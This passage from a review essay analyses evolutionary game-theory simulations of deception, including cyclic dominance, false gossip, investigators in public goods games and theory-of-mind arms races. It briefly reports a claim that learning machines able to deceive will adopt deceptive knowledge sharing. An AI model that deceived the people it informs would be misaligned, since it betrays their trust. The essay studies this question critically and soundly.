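| A cooperator earns | −(1 − p)r | 1 | −r |
| A deceiver earns | −γ | 1 + r − γ | −γ |

When p is high and γ is low, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cooperators displace the honest defectors they recognise, honest defectors displace deceivers because they don't incur γ, and deceivers displace cooperators by exploiting them. On the lattice, this cycle, known as cyclic dominance, produced travelling waves as each strategy spread into areas held by the one it beats. Deceivers could therefore persist even though cooperators never got better at spotting them, because deceivers displaced cooperators in some places while losing ground to honest defectors in others.

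Because of the cycle, a change that should harm one strategy can harm its competitor instead. With r = 0.3 and perfect recognition of honest defectors, a higher cost of deception increased the share of deceivers. The deceivers began to decline only after the honest defectors had died out, and disappeared when γ reached about 0.4.

The payoffs suggest why. When p = 1, honest defectors always earn 0, so all three strategies earn the same only if the other two also earn 0. Deceivers earn 0 when the share of cooperators is γ/(1 + r), and cooperators earn 0 when there are 1/r times as many deceivers as cooperators. With r = 0.3, the balanced shares are:

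| Cost of deception, γ | Cooperators | Deceivers | Honest defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 33% |

Doubling the cost of deception doubles the equilibrium share of deceivers. Deceivers need more cooperators to offset a higher cost, and more cooperators can support more deceivers. A well-mixed population wouldn't settle at this equilibrium, because under the replicator equation any small departure from it grows, but the share of deceivers on the lattice also rose with the cost.

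Better detection also had unexpected effects. With γ = 0.2, raising p reduced the number of honest defectors, which left more room for deceivers, and the share of cooperators hardly changed. In a harsher dilemma, with r = 0.7, cooperators took over the whole lattice at intermediate values of p but shared it at higher ones. At intermediate values, the honest defectors apparently last long enough to eliminate the deceivers, and the cooperators then eliminate the honest defectors.

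Cooperation's victory lasts only because the simulation has no mutation to bring deceivers back. A single new deceiver surrounded by cooperators would earn 4(1.7 − γ) from its four encounters. A cooperator can earn at most 4, so the deceiver would earn more than any other player on the lattice whenever γ is below 0.7.

Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, tried protecting one strategy at a time. They kept the same game but made players of the protected strategy less likely to switch to another, whatever their neighbours earned. The main beneficiary was always the strategy that preys on the protected one:

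| Protected strategy | Strategy that gained |
|---|---|
| Deceivers | Honest defectors |
| Cooperators | Deceivers |
| Honest defectors | Cooperators |

Deceivers that rarely switch last longer and displace more cooperators. Honest defectors then spread because fewer cooperators remain to displace them. Helping cooperators directly can therefore produce more deception, but only while the cycle lasts. When deception carried such a large penalty that honest defectors died out, protecting cooperators no longer increased the number of deceivers.

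In these models, the deceivers' success might depend on which other strategies the modellers included. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this concern with a game in which each player either signals that it will cooperate or stays silent, then cooperates or defects in response to the other player's signal or silence. A strategy specifies whether to signal, how to respond to a signal and how to respond to silence, so there are eight possible strategies, and the game includes all of them. An earlier version by some of the same researchers included only four. Signalling does not reduce a player's payoff, but reasoning reduces it by γ for every strategy except always signalling and cooperating, and always staying silent and defecting.

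On a lattice of 40,000 players with r = 0.2, false signallers, which promise to cooperate and then always defect, thrived only when the reasoning cost was between about 0.08 and 0.2. They took part in the same kind of cycle as Szolnoki and Perc's deceivers. Conditional cooperators, which cooperated only with players that signalled, displaced silent defectors. False signallers then displaced the conditional cooperators, and silent defectors, which had no reasoning cost, displaced the false signallers. At lower reasoning costs, seven strategies coexisted and cooperation was more common. Towards the top of the range, the cost eliminated the false signallers while conditional cooperators survived.

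Song and colleagues conclude that false signalling is fragile and mostly spoils cooperation for others. Their simulation included rare mutations that could bring back a lost strategy, so early extinction alone does not explain why deceivers were absent at other costs. In a milder dilemma, with r = 0.02, a strategy missing from the four-strategy version helped cooperation. Players using it stay silent, distrust anyone who signals, and cooperate only with others that are silent. A list of strategies that seems complete can therefore leave out responses that change how well deceivers do. But the researchers still supplied all eight strategies, including false signalling.

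### When a few deceivers help many defectors

Deceivers can have a large effect on a population while remaining rare. In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) simulated 50 agents that played a Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Many followed rules such as tit for tat, which copies the last move it encountered, or tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Agents remembered the last three moves played against them, but not who had played them.

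A deceiver altered its partner's memory before each game. One method replaced the three remembered moves with random ones, which made the partner's decisions less reliable. The other changed every remembered defection into cooperation, so the partner was more likely to cooperate. Exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. The deceiver lost points for attempting deception, whether or not it worked.

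The populations started with cooperative rules. In the first experiment, on random memories, some runs began with deceivers and others acquired them through mutation, but the outcomes did not differ significantly. Kopp and colleagues conclude that deception will evolve and spread where conditions permit. But every agent inherited a setting for its method of deception, and mutation only had to switch it on, so the researchers had supplied both methods.

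When deceivers randomised memories, those that always defected entered the population and then declined, because deception reduced their payoff and put them at a disadvantage to honest defectors. A few deceivers kept reappearing, which was enough to keep the number of cooperators down, and honest defectors benefited most. When deceivers created false memories of cooperation, they appeared in brief outbreaks. After each outbreak, defectors remained dominant for many generations before cooperators recovered, and then another outbreak followed.

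The success of both methods depended on how many points the deceiver lost by using them. Randomising memories was not sustainable at losses above about 0.2 points per game, while false memories could still spread at losses of up to about 0.9. For comparison, a defector gains 4 points when its partner cooperates instead of defecting. When deceivers lost nothing, cooperation collapsed in just over 500 generations with false memories and just over 2,600 with random ones. In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperation is also at risk when deceivers lose very little.

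The benefit to honest defectors probably depends partly on how memory works in this simulation. If a deceiver erases the remembered defections of an agent playing tit for two tats and then defects, the agent remembers only one defection, so it cooperates with its next partner, who may be an honest defector. An agent playing tit for tat would instead defect against its next partner, who may be a cooperator. If agents could remember who had cheated them, deceivers would bear more of the consequences themselves.

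Kopp and colleagues intended the simulation as a model of fake news. They report that the deceivers' rise and fall closely matched equations for epidemics, which other researchers have fitted to the spread of messages on social media. The match is weak evidence because their equations are very flexible. With four types of agent, for instance, the equation for each type's growth has 14 adjustable terms.

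### False reputations

In larger societies, agents often have to decide whether to help someone they have never met. Under indirect reciprocity, they help those with good reputations, and others who know their own reputation help them later. Reputations spread through gossip, which most models assume is honest. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) allows agents to lie in an established model of this kind.

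In their simulations, 100 agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could help the other, refuse to help or, in some versions, punish the other. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by between 1 and 5. Between rounds, agents asked one another about third parties and adopted the answers. An agent could report reputations honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or always report the opposite of what it believed. At the start, at least 80% of agents were honest and at least 80% followed the cooperative rule.

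Indirect reciprocity works only if reputations are accurate enough. If μ is the probability that an agent has the wrong idea of another's reputation, cooperation requires

1 − 2μ > c/b.

Suppose that one agent in ten reports the opposite of what it believes, and let μ be the chance that a report is wrong. After the report has passed through n agents, 1 − 2μ is 0.8ⁿ. If a helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, the threshold for cooperation is one third. After five retellings, 1 − 2μ is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, just below that threshold. In the simulation, reports could pass through many agents, and honest agents repeated lies they had heard.

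Számadó and colleagues compared four social norms, which are rules for judging an agent by how it treats others. All four approve of helping a recipient in good standing, but they differ on how to judge an agent that meets a recipient in bad standing. Each norm had 1,700 runs under each set of conditions, and cooperation survived for 10,000 steps in very few of them:

| Norm | Reputation after meeting a recipient in bad standing | Survived, 80% start | Survived, 90% start | Survived, harsher punishment |
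|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-standing | good, whatever the agent does | 96 | 107 | does not apply |
| Shunning | bad, whatever the agent does | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Scoring | good for helping, bad for punishing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern-judging | bad for helping, good for refusing | 0 | 0 | does not apply |

The best result, 120 runs, is only 7%. The two norms that lasted longer ignore what an agent does to a recipient in bad standing, which makes them less sensitive to false information. Under stern-judging, by contrast, a lie about one agent leads to wrong judgements about everyone who deals with that agent. For example, an agent that refuses to help someone it correctly believes to be bad will look bad to anyone who has heard that the recipient is good.

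Selection favoured neither honest nor dishonest agents in these simulations, because an agent's reports had no effect on its own payoff. Their shares drifted at random, and the final mix of reporting strategies looked random too. Once reputations had become unreliable, selection favoured agents that never helped anyone. Számadó and colleagues call the false reports strategic deception, but under the functional definition they are only misinformation, because the agents that spread them gained nothing. Cooperation can therefore collapse even when lying brings no benefit, as long as nothing selects for honesty.

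Other signals can stay honest when agents share interests, when lying harms the liar, or when listeners check what they are told. The usual assumptions of indirect reciprocity rule out all three, since agents can say anything without penalty and the same two agents rarely meet twice. Számadó and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Nakamaru and Kawata in which agents lied about their own reputations. Cooperators similar to tit for tat withstood these liars when agents interacted many times in each round and could compare reports with experience, but the liars increased when interactions were few.

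Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that gossip promotes cooperation, but they seldom test whether it still does when people lie. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, most experiments only threaten participants with gossip or give them no incentive to lie. Outside the laboratory, people often have a stake in what others believe about a third person. With stakes like those Wu and colleagues analysed, selection would act on gossip directly instead of leaving honesty to drift.

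## What happens when punishers and investigators are added

Conditional cooperators protect themselves by refusing to help free-riders, but they can't withhold benefits that reach everyone. A shared store of knowledge, for example, is open to people who add nothing to it or who add falsehoods. Cooperators can punish free-riders, but only if they know who the free-riders are. In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues added deceivers, which free-ride while pretending to contribute, to an established model of punishment. They then tested whether agents that investigate could restore cooperation.

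### The game and its nine strategies

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool, which grows and benefits the group. Sarkadi and colleagues simulated 100 agents that played in random groups of five. Under their payoff formulas, each contributor pays 1, which is tripled and split among the other four members, who get 0.75 each. Five contributors therefore earn 3 − 1 = 2 each, and five free-riders earn nothing. But a member that stops contributing is better off by 1, while each of the others loses 0.75.

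The first five strategies below come from *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010). Sarkadi and colleagues added the other four.

| Strategy | Contributes? | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | yes | pays a tax of 0.5 that goes to punishers and investigators |
| Defector | no | free-rides openly |
| Non-participant | stays out | earns 0.3 whatever the others do |
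| Peer-punisher | yes | fines each defector 0.7 and loses 0.7 by doing so |
| Pool-punisher | yes | pays 0.7 into a punishment fund before each game, which adds 0.7 to every defector's fine |
| Deceiver | no | pretends to contribute and so escapes both kinds of punisher |
| Investigator | yes | spends 0.5 on checking each cooperator or deceiver, and another 0.5 on punishing each deceiver it catches |
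| Peer-hybrid | yes | acts as both peer-punisher and investigator |
| Pool-hybrid | yes | acts as both pool-punisher and investigator |

An agent meets only four of the other 99 in each game. The formulas therefore add up the tax, fines and checking costs over the whole population and multiply them by 4/99, so a cooperator's tax comes to about 0.02 per game. The contribution and the pool-punisher's fee apply in full. Agents copy others that earn more, but with probability 0.001 they switch to a random strategy instead.

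Sigmund and colleagues found that free-riders take over for good if everyone has to play, but not if agents can opt out. Agents surrounded by free-riders do better to leave than to play. Once most have left, the few that still play form small groups, and contributors that happen to meet each other do well enough for others to copy them. Without punishers, the population keeps cycling. In the limit of strong imitation and rare random switches, it spends half its time with nobody playing, a quarter with everyone contributing and a quarter with everyone free-riding.

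### What pretending costs

Sarkadi and colleagues based the deceiver's costs on two theories. According to interpersonal deception theory, deceiving takes mental effort, and the strain makes deceivers reveal clues, though less so if they are skilled communicators. According to truth-default theory, people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, so deceiving is easier where trust is high.

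Write D for the number of open defectors, A for the number of agents that contribute or pretend to, I for the number of investigators, and k for the deceiver's skill, between 0 and 1. Then

trust t = (100 − D) / 100

cognitive load = A × (1 − t) × (1 − k)

leakage = I × (1 − k) × 0.8

cost of deceiving per game = (load + leakage) × 4/99.

A includes the other deceivers because a deceiver mistakes them for cooperators. In the leakage formula, 1 − k is the risk of getting caught and 0.8 is the penalty.

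Suppose that 30 agents defect openly, 20 stay out, and 50 contribute or pretend to. Trust is then 0.7. With a skill of 0.5 and no investigators, the load is 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5, which comes to about 0.30 per game. In other words, a deceiver meets about two agents per game that it has to convince, and spends 0.15 on each. It saves a contribution of 1 by doing so. If ten of the 50 are deceivers and the other 40 are plain cooperators, the payoffs per game are:

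| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defector | 1.48 |
| Deceiver | 1.18 |
| Cooperator | 0.46 |
| Non-participant | 0.30 |

Open defectors do best here because nobody punishes them. If at least 11 of the 40 cooperators were peer-punishers, the fines they imposed would leave defectors worse off than deceivers.

When nobody defects openly, trust is 1 and the load is zero, so deceivers save their contribution without losing anything. The load peaks at only 0.51 per game, with 50 open defectors and 50 other players. Without investigators, deceivers of this skill therefore always earn more than cooperators.

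Each investigator lowers a deceiver's payoff by only 0.016. In the example above, 45 of the 50 agents would have to be investigators before a deceiver did worse than a plain cooperator. Investigators also lose a lot themselves, because they have to check honest agents too. In a population with 20 cooperators, 20 deceivers and 10 investigators, each investigator loses about 1.01 per game by investigating, as much as it contributes to the common good, and gets back 0.04 from the tax.

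Only open defection lowers trust in these formulas. Deceivers count as trustworthy even after investigators catch them, so a population of only deceivers would have perfect trust. This fits truth-default theory poorly, since evidence of deception is one thing that makes people suspicious. It also means that replacing a cooperator with a deceiver makes deceiving no harder for the other deceivers, so deception lacks the negative frequency dependence that limits it in many other models.

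If deceivers instead lowered trust as much as defectors do, each deceiver would lose 2.02x per game in a population of only cooperators and deceivers, where x is the share of deceivers. A cooperator loses 1.02, including the tax, so deceivers would stop spreading once they made up about half the population. McNally and Jackson obtained a stable mixture by assuming a similar effect.

### Results of the six games

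Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game, all with cooperators, defectors and non-participants. The first two had the same punishers, but only the second had deceivers. The other four kept the deceivers and changed the enforcers. They ran each version 1,000 times at each of two strengths of social learning, which they call weak or intermediate (s = 1,000) and strong (s approaching infinity). Each run had 100,000 games. The figures are long-run averages, and "cooperative" includes every strategy that contributes.

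| Enforcers available | Cooperative, s = 1,000 | Cooperative, strong | Deceivers, s = 1,000 | Deceivers, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer- and pool-punishers, without deceivers | 99.8% | 99.9% | none | none |
| Peer- and pool-punishers | 19.3% | 19.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Pool-punishers and investigators | 18.7% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
| Peer-punishers and investigators | 20.2% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 25.1% |
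| Pool-hybrids | 13.9% | 13.4% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Peer-hybrids | 27.8% | 77.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |

Without deceivers, almost every agent became a peer-punisher. Once deceivers were available, about 62% of the population were free-riders, and slightly more than half of those were open defectors. Most of the other agents stayed out or punished their peers. Separate investigators reduced the number of deceivers somewhat, but open defectors increased and cooperation hardly changed. Pool-hybrids did even worse than separate investigators.

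Peer-hybrids were the only enforcers that restored cooperation, and only under the strongest social learning. Under that condition, they made up 74.2% of the population, while deceivers fell to 6.3% and open defectors to 9.6%. At s = 1,000, peer-hybrids made up only 18.4%, and free-riders still outnumbered contributors.

### Why most enforcers fail

Punishers alone can't stop deceivers. An open defector among 99 peer-punishers saves 1 but loses 2.8 in fines. A deceiver in the same population also saves 1 but loses nothing, because it escapes the fines and no one has lowered trust by defecting openly. Others copy the deceiver until hardly anyone contributes.

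The deceivers' success doesn't last either. When everyone is a deceiver, payoffs are close to zero. An open defector does slightly better because it doesn't have to pretend, and a non-participant does better still. Agents then leave the game, and contributors can return. The averages in the table therefore probably describe a population that keeps cycling through these strategies, not a stable mixture. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers also destroyed cooperation and then lost to honest defectors, but cooperation could not recover.

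The collapse follows almost directly from the rule that punishers never punish deceivers. Any free-rider with the same immunity would have spread among peer-punishers, whether or not it deceived anyone. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) uses the same baseline model to study free-riders that bribe a central authority. With its main settings, a bribe takes 0.35 from the briber, close to the 0.30 that a deceiver loses in the example above. Bribery also made cooperation collapse when agents relied on strong central punishment.

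Deceivers can invade a population of peer-punishers, and open defectors can invade a population of investigators. To keep both out, a population of 100 would need at least 62 investigators and 36 peer-punishers, which leaves almost no room for variation. When there is nobody to punish, the two types earn the same, so nothing keeps their numbers at those levels. Peer-hybrids, which combine the two roles, need no such balance. A lone deceiver among 99 of them loses 1.6 in penalties and a lone defector loses 2.8 in fines, both more than the 1 that each saves.

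Pool-hybrids could catch both kinds of free-rider too, but they put 0.7 into the punishment fund in every game. A plain cooperator among them puts nothing into the fund and earns about 0.73 more. Cooperators therefore replace most of the enforcers, and free-riders can then spread again.

Raising the penalty for deception reduced the number of deceivers in every game with investigators, but it increased cooperation only where the investigators were hybrids. With pool-hybrids, the penalty had to rise from 0.8 to more than 800 before cooperation began to increase. At that level, a single pool-hybrid reduces each deceiver's payoff by about 16 per game, more than five times what anyone can earn from the common good.

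### An advantage of 0.0002

In the model by Sigmund and colleagues, the strength of social learning, s, sets how strongly copying depends on differences in payoff. Capraro and colleagues' die game uses the same copying rule, with the equivalent of s set to 10. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude from the peer-hybrids' success under strong social learning that agents need to learn quickly to identify and punish deceivers, but s does not measure how quickly agents learn.

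At s = 1,000, an agent has a more than 99.99% chance of copying another that earns just 0.01 more. If Sarkadi and colleagues used the same rule, their weaker setting is still strong, and it differs from the stronger one only when payoffs are within a few thousandths of each other. This would explain why the choice of setting made almost no difference in five of the six games.

One very small gap does matter in the game with peer-hybrids. When a single plain cooperator appears among 99 peer-hybrids, it pays a tax of 0.5. Each hybrid spends 0.5 checking the cooperator but gets back its share of the tax, 0.5/99 or about 0.005. Multiplying this 0.005 difference by 4/99 gives the hybrids a lead of about 0.0002 per game.

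With infinite s, even this is enough to stop any hybrid from copying the cooperator. At s = 1,000, a hybrid that compares itself with the cooperator has a 45% chance of switching, and a cooperator that compares itself with a hybrid has a 55% chance. Nearly half of lone cooperators are therefore joined by a second before they disappear. Two cooperators still lose 0.5 each, but every hybrid now loses 1 by checking them, so the cooperators are ahead by 0.02. Almost everyone then copies them until only one or two hybrids are left, too few to deter free-riders.

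Strong social learning doesn't remove this weakness completely, because a second cooperator can appear at random before the first has disappeared. That may be why the peer-hybrids' share varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

The hybrids' advantage also depends on Sarkadi and colleagues' choice to set the tax and the cost of checking an agent to the same value, 0.5. According to the published formulas, even a lone cooperator would do better than the hybrids if the tax were 0.49, and the hybrids' lead would be about a hundred times as large if the tax were 1. In the simulations, a higher tax did increase the number of peer-hybrids, but in the game without investigators it increased deception, presumably because cooperators pay the tax and deceivers don't.

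Cooperators that leave punishment to others are known as second-order free-riders, and they were already a problem in the baseline model. When there are no defectors, peer-punishers and plain cooperators earn the same there, so cooperators can increase by chance until defectors invade. Sigmund and colleagues calculated the peer-punishers' long-run share in a population of M agents as

(3M + 6) / (3M + 23),

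or about 95% when M is 100. The 99.8% that Sarkadi and colleagues report is probably higher because their tax puts a lone cooperator 0.02 behind the peer-punishers. In another model, by Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, small payments from cooperators to punishers likewise helped honest punishment to spread. Peer-hybrids lose most of this protection because they spend the tax on checking the agents that pay it. Investigators would need no tax if they profited from the liars they caught, as punishers do in the simulation by Clark and Kimbrough.

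### Central and decentralised enforcement

Sarkadi and colleagues treat pool-hybrids as a central institution and peer-hybrids as a decentralised one. They conclude that societies should let members check what others share and punish those who deceive, rather than regulate public knowledge centrally. One of their examples is Silk Road, an illegal online market whose users reviewed sellers in public forums and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. But reviewers can also lie, and in simulations by Számadó and colleagues, false reports about others were enough to undermine cooperation.

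The comparison between the two kinds of hybrid is weak evidence against central enforcement, because it leaves out the fines on non-paying cooperators that made central enforcement work in the baseline model. Pool-punishers commit themselves before the game, so anyone can see which cooperators have not paid into the fund. When Sigmund and colleagues allowed pool-punishers to fine those cooperators also, pool-punishers took over and stayed dominant. Without such fines, they made up only a seventh of the population in the long run, and about 0.3% when they also had to compete with peer-punishers. Sarkadi and colleagues replaced the fines with the tax, but the tax is only 0.02 per game, which makes little difference to a cooperator that avoids a fee of 0.7.

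Sarkadi and colleagues cite the bribery model by Abdallah and colleagues as further support for decentralised enforcement, but its results are more mixed. When central punishment was weak, peer-punishers made up about 93% of the population and kept bribery rare. Strong central punishment suppressed the peer-punishers too, and bribers reached 19%. Abdallah and colleagues then added agents that both paid into the central fund and punished free-riders directly. These agents reached 96% under strong central punishment, even though they paid for both systems. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both kinds of enforcement. Sarkadi and colleagues didn't test a strategy that combines both kinds of punishment with investigation.

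People may also prefer central enforcement, as Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) concluded from a laboratory study of common goods in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*. They point out that commuters hardly ever attack fare-dodgers, because modern societies leave most punishment to institutions such as the police. Both institutions and individuals make mistakes, but the investigators in Sarkadi and colleagues' model never punish an honest agent. Sarkadi and colleagues warn that suspicion can create false evidence. Shakespeare's Othello accuses Desdemona of infidelity and takes her distress at the accusation as proof of guilt.

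### How deceivers entered the population

Each set of simulations began with 100 open defectors, and each later run started with the population left by the previous one. Deceivers therefore had to enter through random switches and spread because others copied them. This is a fair test of whether deception can spread from nothing to almost a third of a population, but it does not show that agents would discover deception. The simulations included deceiving, with its immunity from punishment, in a list of strategies from which agents could switch at random.

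Sarkadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that machines able to deceive and to learn from social interaction "will eventually adopt deceptive knowledge sharing behaviour". Their simulations support a conditional version: agents that copy success will take up deception if it is already an option, protects free-riders from punishment, and reduces their payoff less than contributing does.

They also report that deception becomes an evolutionarily stable strategy as skill approaches its maximum, with or without peer-hybrids. This follows from the formulas for load and leakage, which both contain the factor 1 − k, where k is skill. At k = 1, deceivers lose nothing by pretending and investigators never catch them. Peer-hybrids become vulnerable well before that point, because a lone deceiver among 99 of them loses 3.2 × (1 − k) per game, which is less than the contribution it saves once k is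 above about 0.7.

If agents can leave the game, even perfectly skilled deceivers aren't evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, which requires resisting every rare alternative strategy. In a population made up entirely of deceivers, nobody contributes and everyone earns about zero. A single non-participant earns 0.3, so others copy it. Highly skilled deceivers may well still be the most common type in the simulations.

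In this model, all deceivers are equally skilled and skill does not evolve, so selection can't produce better liars or better investigators. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* describes a later game in which agents differ in how well they reason about one another's minds. *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception* (Sarkadi, 2024) again uses public goods games, to study how mixed societies of humans and machines respond to large-scale deceptive attacks when agents have only a limited ability to adapt. Sarkadi calls the answers tentative, and wrote later that year in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* that no computational theory yet fully explained the role of deception in such societies.

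## Whether better detection stops deception or refines it

Deceivers and those they deceive can both improve in nature, unlike in Sarkadi and colleagues' public goods games. For example, some plants and predators imitate the mating signals of other species to attract insects. Lehtonen (2014) argues in *Sexual deception* that if the insects are worse off for responding, selection should favour insects that can tell real signals from false ones, and then mimics that copy the signals more closely.

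Once insects can spot a crude copy, it stops working and a closer one becomes worth producing. Biologists call this sequence an arms race. How far it goes depends on how hard each improvement is to produce and what else the insects can do.

### When checking is worthwhile

A listener that can check signals has three options. It can trust them all, check each one before acting, or ignore them all. As in the listener's threshold, let G be the gain from acting on a true signal, L the loss from acting on a false one, and h the share of signals that are honest. If a check costs k and is always right, the listener earns on average:

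- hG − (1 − h)L by trusting;
- hG − k by checking;
- 0 by ignoring.

Checking is better than trusting when (1 − h)L is more than k, and better than ignoring when hG is more than k. Take the bird that gains 2 by following a true food call and loses 8 in a fight if the call is false. Its best choice depends on how many of the calls are false:

| Cost of a check | Trust | Check | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
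| 0.4 | below 5% false | 5% to 80% | above 80% |
| 0.8 | below 10% false | 10% to 60% | above 60% |
| 1.2 | below 15% false | 15% to 40% | above 40% |
| 1.6 or more | below 20% false | never | above 20% |

Even perfect checks can't remove all false calls if checking takes any time or effort, because listeners do better to stop checking once false calls are rare enough, and deceivers can then increase again. A deceiver that makes itself harder to check raises k, which lets more false calls go unchecked but also brings listeners closer to ignoring everyone. Checking is never worthwhile if k is above GL/(G + L).

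Some deception does not lead to an arms race. If L is smaller than k, listeners do better to trust signals than to check them, no matter how many are false. False alarm calls may be an example, since fleeing from one does little harm.

Listeners' ability to detect deception may matter more than the penalty they impose for it. In *Shibboleth*, an agent-based model in which mimics copy a group's signals, recognition of dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than the penalty for cheating did.

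### How long a race lasts

*A sheep in wolf's clothing* (2019) analyses an arms race between prey and predators in which prey mimic the cues that predators rely on. Predators can evolve ways to detect the mimics, or they can stop using the cue and respond to all prey alike. Write B for the benefit of deceiving, K for what a predator loses by responding indiscriminately, and c_D and c_R for the costs of the next form of deception and the next form of detection. The race continues as long as

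c_D < B and c_R < K.

K sets the limit on detection because a predator can always respond indiscriminately instead. Detecting the latest disguise isn't worthwhile if it harms the predator more than responding indiscriminately would.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first disguise and the first form of detection each reduce fitness by 1, and that the reduction doubles with every improvement. Let B be 10 and K be 5. Predators can evolve the first three forms of detection, which reduce their fitness by 1, 2 and 4. Prey can evolve a fourth disguise, because the reduction of 8 is less than B, but predators won't match it because 8 is more than K. If K is 10 instead, predators do match the fourth disguise, and the race ends there because a fifth would reduce the prey's fitness by 16. If K is below 1, no race starts, since predators do best to disregard the cue from the beginning.

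When the drawbacks of further improvements outweigh the benefits, the population in the 2019 model settles into a mix of honest prey, prey that deceive in various ways, predators that trust the cue, and predators that detect deception in various ways. Deception persists after the arms race ends, and several successive forms of disguise can coexist.

In a 2018 thesis also called *A sheep in wolf's clothing*, Zareyan examined what kind of deception survives. Zareyan calls deception deeper when it falsifies more signals. Deception was deeper when detectors checked more signals, when their errors harmed them more, and when successful deception brought a larger benefit. Deep deceivers were most common when errors greatly harmed detectors and shallower deception was easy to detect. Better detection of shallow deception can therefore reduce it while making deeper deception more common.

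Zareyan took the thesis's question from the biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because liars who believe their own lies give off fewer telltale cues. Zareyan modelled only the part of this idea that applies to other organisms, the evolution of costly deception across many signals, so the results support Trivers at most indirectly.

### Modelling other minds

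Deceivers can also improve by reasoning about what their victims believe. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind. An agent without it can only learn patterns in what others do. First-order theory of mind lets an agent consider what another agent believes, and second-order theory of mind lets it consider what the other agent believes about the first agent's beliefs.

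According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, such abilities evolved because they helped individuals deceive and manipulate one another. Deception doesn't require them, as the robots with blue lamps showed. Critics of the animal research also argue that animals could learn seemingly deceptive behaviour from experience. But an agent that can model its victim could adapt a lie to the victim's expectations without generations of trial and error.

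In Sarkadi's Evolutionary Deception Game (*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, 2023), deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind evolve in the same society. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle in which each side's advance put pressure on the other. Population size and the strength of social learning also influenced which strategies dominated.

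This requirement puts investigators at a disadvantage if there is a highest level of reasoning. Suppose that level is 3. An investigator at level 3 can dominate a deceiver at level 2, but only an investigator at level 4 could dominate a deceiver at level 3, and no agent can reach level 4. Unless something else limits the most sophisticated deceivers, such as the effort their reasoning takes, better detection by itself would push deceivers up to level 3.

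An agent may be able to defend itself against a deceiver without out-thinking it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues developed one such defence in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024). An agent with a lower level of theory of mind can't correctly infer the intentions of one with a higher level, but it can notice behaviour it doesn't expect. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, conclude from this and earlier work that such defences work only when agents care solely about their own payoffs. When agents want to do better than others, even at their own expense, deception becomes the best strategy and is probably impossible to deter. In Morgan and Steiglitz's replicator equation, rules that reward relative success also favoured spite.

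### Where deeper reasoning stops helping

If each further level of reasoning helped as much as the last, a race might continue as long as brains could grow. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured the benefit by having simulated agents with different orders of theory of mind play against each other. The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game. In the bidding game, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses one in each of five rounds, and the higher token wins the round.

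Rock-paper-scissors shows how the orders differ. Suppose that both players have mostly played rock so far, and that each agent assumes its opponent reasons one order below it:

| Order of theory of mind | Expects the opponent to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | rock | paper |
| First | paper | scissors |
| Second | scissors | rock |
| Third | rock | paper |

Agents with first-order and second-order theory of mind clearly outperformed less sophisticated opponents in all four games, while third-order agents gained little more. In rock-paper-scissors, this might be because there are only three moves, so a third-order agent makes the same move as an agent with no theory of mind. But third-order reasoning also had limited benefit in another version, which has five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, so agents of all four orders would choose different moves.

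These results support the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis only indirectly, and only up to the second order. The games have no signals, so outguessing an opponent is not the same as misleading it. The agents also competed without reproducing, so De Weerd and colleagues measured an advantage that selection could act on, but not its evolution. In each game, a player that chooses its moves at random can't be outguessed by an opponent of any order, much as a listener that ignores signals can't be misled.

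In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), agents evolved under selection while playing the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or continuing it for the chance of a larger reward later. Selection favoured agents that reasoned only a limited number of steps ahead, as long as they sometimes made mistakes and the later rewards were tempting enough. An optimistic bias evolved along with this limited reasoning.

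People seem to reason to a similar depth when they can lie. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues let participants signal their next move in a 24-move game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Players could score more by keeping to their signals, but they mostly lied, and they usually used no more than second-order theory of mind.

The value of sophistication also depends on how completely it lets an agent fool others. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) assumes that a successful deceiver can make its opponent expect any action, even one that nobody in the population ever takes. Higher levels of sophistication should have a smaller evolutionary advantage when deception is weaker, according to the paper.

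### Buyers that bluff and sellers that stop listening

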